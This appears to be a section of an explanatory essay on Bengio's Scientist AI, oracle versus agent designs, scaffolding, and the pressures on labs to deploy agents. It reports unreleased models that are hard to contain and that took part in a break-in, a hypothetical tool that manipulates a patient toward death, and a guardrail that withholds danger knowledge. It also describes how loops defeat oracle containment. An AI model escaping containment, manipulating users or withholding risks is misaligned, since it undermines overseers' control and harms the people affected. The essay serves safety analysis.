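Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. Software would have to process an enormous amount of text, including jokes, anonymous posts and tables of possibly invented figures. If it put a fraudulent trial's readings into the factual format, the predictor would treat them as true. Bengio and colleagues would record anything doubtful as a communication act, and have the system express more uncertainty where the rewriting might be wrong. This helps keep false claims out of the factual data, but it also leaves the predictor fewer facts to learn from.

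In fields such as history and psychology, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the predictor might learn to interpret "the extract lowers blood pressure" as "experts say that the extract lowers blood pressure". This is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor should learn the literal meaning because it explains more of the data. If the extract works, that fact helps explain the manufacturer's claim, the patients' posts and the trial readings, whereas what experts say would not explain the readings.

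*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives this idea some support. The researchers built an artificial world in which every subject had one correct attribute. Each training example made two statements, which were either both reliable or both open to random errors. A model could predict the second statement better if it represented whether the first was true, so training it to predict text encouraged it to represent truth. But the false statements in this world were random. Real people often share the same false belief, and then a model can predict what they say without representing that the belief is false.

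Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem completely. A network might hold knowledge that it can't put into words or that its explanations omit. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, claims only that the system won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge. That would be enough for many uses, but not for a guardrail that withheld its knowledge of a danger and reported a low risk.

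### Does the theorem assume what it should prove?

According to the theorem, dangerous predictors will be rare after training if they are rare at first and training doesn't make them much more common. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is just algebra once one accepts the condition on training. The formal condition requires only that *C*_bad be finite, but a finite *C*_bad can still be too large for the bound to be useful.

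The theorem is still useful because it splits a vague question, whether training will create hidden goals, into two narrower ones that researchers can study separately. But calling it a mathematical guarantee of safety would be misleading, because only informal arguments support the claim that either number is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

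*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the method falls short in theory and practice, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design avoids that difficulty because *Q* predicts the effects of its own published answers, although developers never reward it for those effects.

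### Progress toward a working system

In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI, so there are no published results showing whether the design predicts as well as an ordinary language model or behaves differently from one. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would monitor other companies' AI systems.

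Lack of money and computing power is an obstacle. Wiblin writes in a summary of his April interview with Bengio that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale system would cost billions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components.

A cheaper first step would be to continue training an existing language model on contextualized data. Researchers could ask it the same question in the factual format and as a prediction of what people would say, and check that the answers differ where people are known to be wrong. They could also reword or translate a question to see whether the probability changes. Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could provide evidence that their approach makes a model safer and more accurate. But the finished predictor is meant to be trained from a randomly initialized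 network, and an existing model may already have absorbed goals from human writing. A good result would therefore be better evidence about the effect of the new training data than about whether a predictor can avoid acquiring goals from the start.

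## Would developers keep an oracle to answering questions?

Developers probably wouldn't limit a capable oracle to answering questions for long, because a system that also acts on its answers saves more labor and works faster. Between 2022 and 2026, developers gave chatbots the ability to carry out tasks. The same pressure would apply to a predictor without goals, since its customers could connect it to software that acts. People were already debating this ten years before ChatGPT.

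### The dispute over tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. The program doesn't act to maximize anything in the world, so tricking the driver would serve no goal. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like this by default, because nearly all existing software did.

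Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If a tool needed more data, it would recommend collecting some and leave the decision to people. He distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he took to mean an agent trapped in a box. But the tool is an oracle under the 2012 definition, because it acts only through its answers.

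Yudkowsky, who had cofounded the charity, replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a design. Someone would have to write software that works out what the user wants, predicts the results of each plan, searches through more plans than any computer could examine, and explains the one it chooses. Each part could go wrong. Suppose the program prefers answers that lead to cheap cures and accurate beliefs. If a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the program might reply that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then gives up and dies, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

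Yudkowsky also doubted that people could follow the explanations. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could justify a move only by showing billions of positions. He argued that a planner that outdid humanity would need to do original research, and so would have to write and run its own programs. People took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they did it by inventing new programs. He also pointed out that much existing software, such as a car's stability control, acts without asking permission.

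Both men were partly right. The first version of ChatGPT was close to what Karnofsky had described, a general system that replied and then waited. Yudkowsky had treated understanding the user as a hard problem of formal design, but language models learned from text to interpret ordinary requests, without anyone writing down a formula. Karnofsky was wrong to expect transparency. A language model doesn't score the options in a separate step, so programmers can't simply display the scores. A customer can also add the step that carries out the action as easily as a programmer can leave it out.

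### Why agents might win

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools by acting faster and learning better.

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose an AI takes one minute to propose each step of a job, and a person takes nine minutes to approve it. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only one minute in ten, but removing the person would make the job ten times as fast. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time, no improvement in the AI can speed up the work by more than a factor of 1/*h*. As the AI gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

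The people may also stop making the decisions more accurate. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The argument about learning is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to observe. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A system that is given results for random doses needs roughly a thousand results to locate the threshold to within about a milligram. A system that chooses each dose can start in the middle and keep halving the range, so it needs about ten. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which reached a professional level at the board game Go by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only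 after it played against itself.

He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and an agent that could safely do nothing may still do something harmful.

The argument about speed has held up well, but the argument about learning has held up less completely. Language models got most of their knowledge from a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool learns. Developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But many of the choices on Gwern's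 list happen inside the computer, such as which part of a question to focus on and how long to think about it. An oracle can make all of these choices while only answering questions. It gives up only experiments in the outside world, and it could ask people to run those. Agents therefore have a large advantage in getting things done, but probably a much smaller one in intelligence.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, offers another reason to expect the change. The best plan for reaching an owner's goal makes good use of all the owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most valuable. An honest tool might therefore recommend that its owner turn it into an agent.

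### How a loop makes an agent

Turning a question-answerer into an agent takes only a scaffold. Suppose a hospital pharmacy needs 500 doses of a drug by Friday.

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of available actions (search the web, send an email, place an order) and a record of what has happened so far. It asks for the next step.
2. The model answers, "Email the three approved suppliers and ask for their prices."
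3. The scaffold sends the emails.
4. It adds the suppliers' replies to the record and goes back to step 1. It stops when the model answers that the job is done, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

The model only answers questions, and each answer would look harmless on a screen. But the model and the scaffold together pursue a goal for days, adjust to setbacks and spend money.

Such loops often fail if the model is unreliable. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the job, a 50-step job succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. Small gains in reliability therefore greatly increase what an agent can finish, which gives developers a strong reason to train models on whole tasks and reward success.

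The loop defeats some of the safety arguments for oracles and leaves others standing.

| Safety argument | What happens to it in a loop |
| --- | --- |
| The oracle has no connection to the outside | It fails, because the scaffold has one |
| A reset after each question prevents long plans | It fails, because the scaffold's record carries the plan forward |
| A person decides whether to act | It fails unless the scaffold waits for approval |
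| The oracle can choose only from a short list | It weakens, because many small permitted steps can add up to a harmful one |
| The oracle gains nothing by manipulation | It holds for the model's own incentives if nobody trains the model on the loop's results |
| People can check the answer | It holds where software can do the checking, as with formal proofs |
| A guardrail withholds dangerous answers | It can still help, by estimating the harm from each action before the scaffold takes it |

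A predictor without goals would still be a better core for an agent than a model with hidden ones. The agent's goal would be written in the scaffold in ordinary language, where people could read, change or delete it. But the safety theorem for Scientist AI doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. And once developers reward a model for finishing the pharmacy's order, its training is no longer consequence-invariant. A developer who began with a safe predictor and a simple loop could therefore lose the main reason for trusting the predictor by training it to work better in the loop.

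### From chatbots to agents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a system that could only reply. Within five months, a programmer had published Auto-GPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to carry out multi-step tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic let Claude operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

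METR measures the progress of AI agents by their "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

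From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The scale is least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

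These figures probably overstate how long an agent can work unsupervised in an ordinary job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weaker where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. On work like this, an AI that advises a person may still do better than one that acts alone. But neither finding suggests that developers are returning to systems that only answer questions.

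### Who wants agents, and who might not

An oracle only gives advice, so a company that asks one how to fix a program still needs an engineer to make the changes, while an agent can make them itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, gives the simplest explanation for why laboratories make their systems act: it makes business sense and their users want it.

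Rivalry makes it harder for any one company to hold back. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) describes chief executives who face shareholder pressure and believe they are in a race. Each American company thinks it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and all argue that China must not get there first. Bengio rejects these arguments because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 and described "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race.

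In 2012 Karnofsky responded to the objection that people would build agents to gain power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The companies building agents in 2026 don't fit this description very well. They release agents under competitive pressure, but they also test them and employ many safety researchers. Research on making agents safe can therefore reach the people who build them, although they may release agents before it is finished.

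Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Liability can make it cheaper to use an AI for advice than to let it act alone. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing $1 million in damage, which its owner must pay for. The expected damage is $100 a task. If a human check costs $20 and catches half of the harmful actions, it saves $50, so the owner keeps the check. But if the agent improves until the chance is 1 in 100,000, the check saves only $5 and the owner drops it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage is more than the company could ever pay, and those are the disasters that matter most. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how much developers have to fear from the courts.

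Some customers need only advice, because a judge, a doctor or a minister has to take personal responsibility for a decision and the law may forbid them to delegate it. Their demand gives developers a reason to keep selling systems that answer questions, but no reason to stop selling agents to everyone else. These customers may also stop reading the recommendations they approve. If an official approves 200 a day, the approval is a formality, and the system has most of the influence an agent would have.

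### Keeping the strongest models inside the laboratory

By late 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop releasing their strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

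A company that kept its model private could still sell products based on it for science, mathematics or business. If those products only gave answers, the public could use the model only as an oracle. Customers couldn't run it in a loop without the company's knowledge, and criminals would have to steal the model to copy it. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

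But the same model could be an agent for the company's own staff. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The 2026 Hugging Face break-in supports this, because unreleased models took part in it.

Internal models also help build their successors, which is some of the most consequential work they could do. METR examined this work at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A laboratory that restricted its own models to answering questions would give up part of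 this speed, and its rivals might not.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was following such a restriction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but even under this unusually open arrangement, the public can't check most of the reasoning. Secrecy would also let the owners keep the advantages of an oracle to themselves.

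### Proposals to favor systems that don't act

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that governments prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would encourage "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these. An oracle could qualify even if it were very general and intelligent, because it wouldn't be autonomous. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, with more lenient terms for safer ones. This would strengthen the financial case for building systems that only give advice. He would also limit the computing power used to train or run any model, which would restrict very large oracles too.

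The main difficulty is that autonomy often comes from the scaffold, the software built around the model. A regulator could approve a model as a tool, and a customer could turn it into an agent the same day. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for this and cut the customer off, but nobody can do so once the model can be downloaded. Regulators would also have to decide how much autonomy is too much. A system that searches the web before answering has some autonomy, and so does one that drafts an email and sends it after ten seconds unless someone objects.

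Favoring tools might make agents more dangerous later. *llms as a planning overhang*, a forum post, considers a policy of restricting agents and promoting language models that only plan and predict. It objects that people will build agents anyway, and that those agents will then have excellent planners to use. The post raises the alternative of developing agents sooner, while planners are weak. By 2026 planners were already strong and agents were widely used, so this alternative would now achieve little. The objection still applies to a superhuman oracle, which would give the first agent connected to it an enormous advantage.

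Bengio wants to build a safe alternative outside the companies. In October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which had raised roughly $35 million by April, and that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. He asked researchers at the leading laboratories to consider leaving to join such efforts, though he acknowledged that those who stay have far more information and resources. LawZero intends Scientist AI to serve first as a guardrail for companies' systems, so his plan doesn't require everyone to give up agents and is easier to adopt than a ban. But a good guardrail would also make customers more comfortable with agents, which might then spread faster.

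International agreement could relieve the pressure on each company and country, but Bengio's own historical example is discouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first.

### Would anyone use the box?

Critics complain that containment researchers long studied whether a box could work and seldom whether anyone would use it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper and the work of Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy are mostly about whether methods of control would succeed. But even a perfect box protects the world only if everyone who can build a dangerous oracle keeps it inside. If ten organizations each had an independent 90% chance of doing so for a year, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten did. Their decisions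 would not be independent, though, because one release would put pressure on the others to follow.

Some researchers reply that the plan was for one careful group to have the only oracle for perhaps six months, and to use its answers to build something that could protect the world from less careful groups. Nobody serious, they say, expected many organizations to keep oracles boxed for years. A leaky box might then be good enough, because it would only have to hold for a short time. But the plan requires one group to have a clear lead and everyone else to trust that group with extraordinary power, which may be why researchers seldom stated it in public. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far stronger than the ones they sell, and each is afraid of falling behind, so neither could count on having six months alone.
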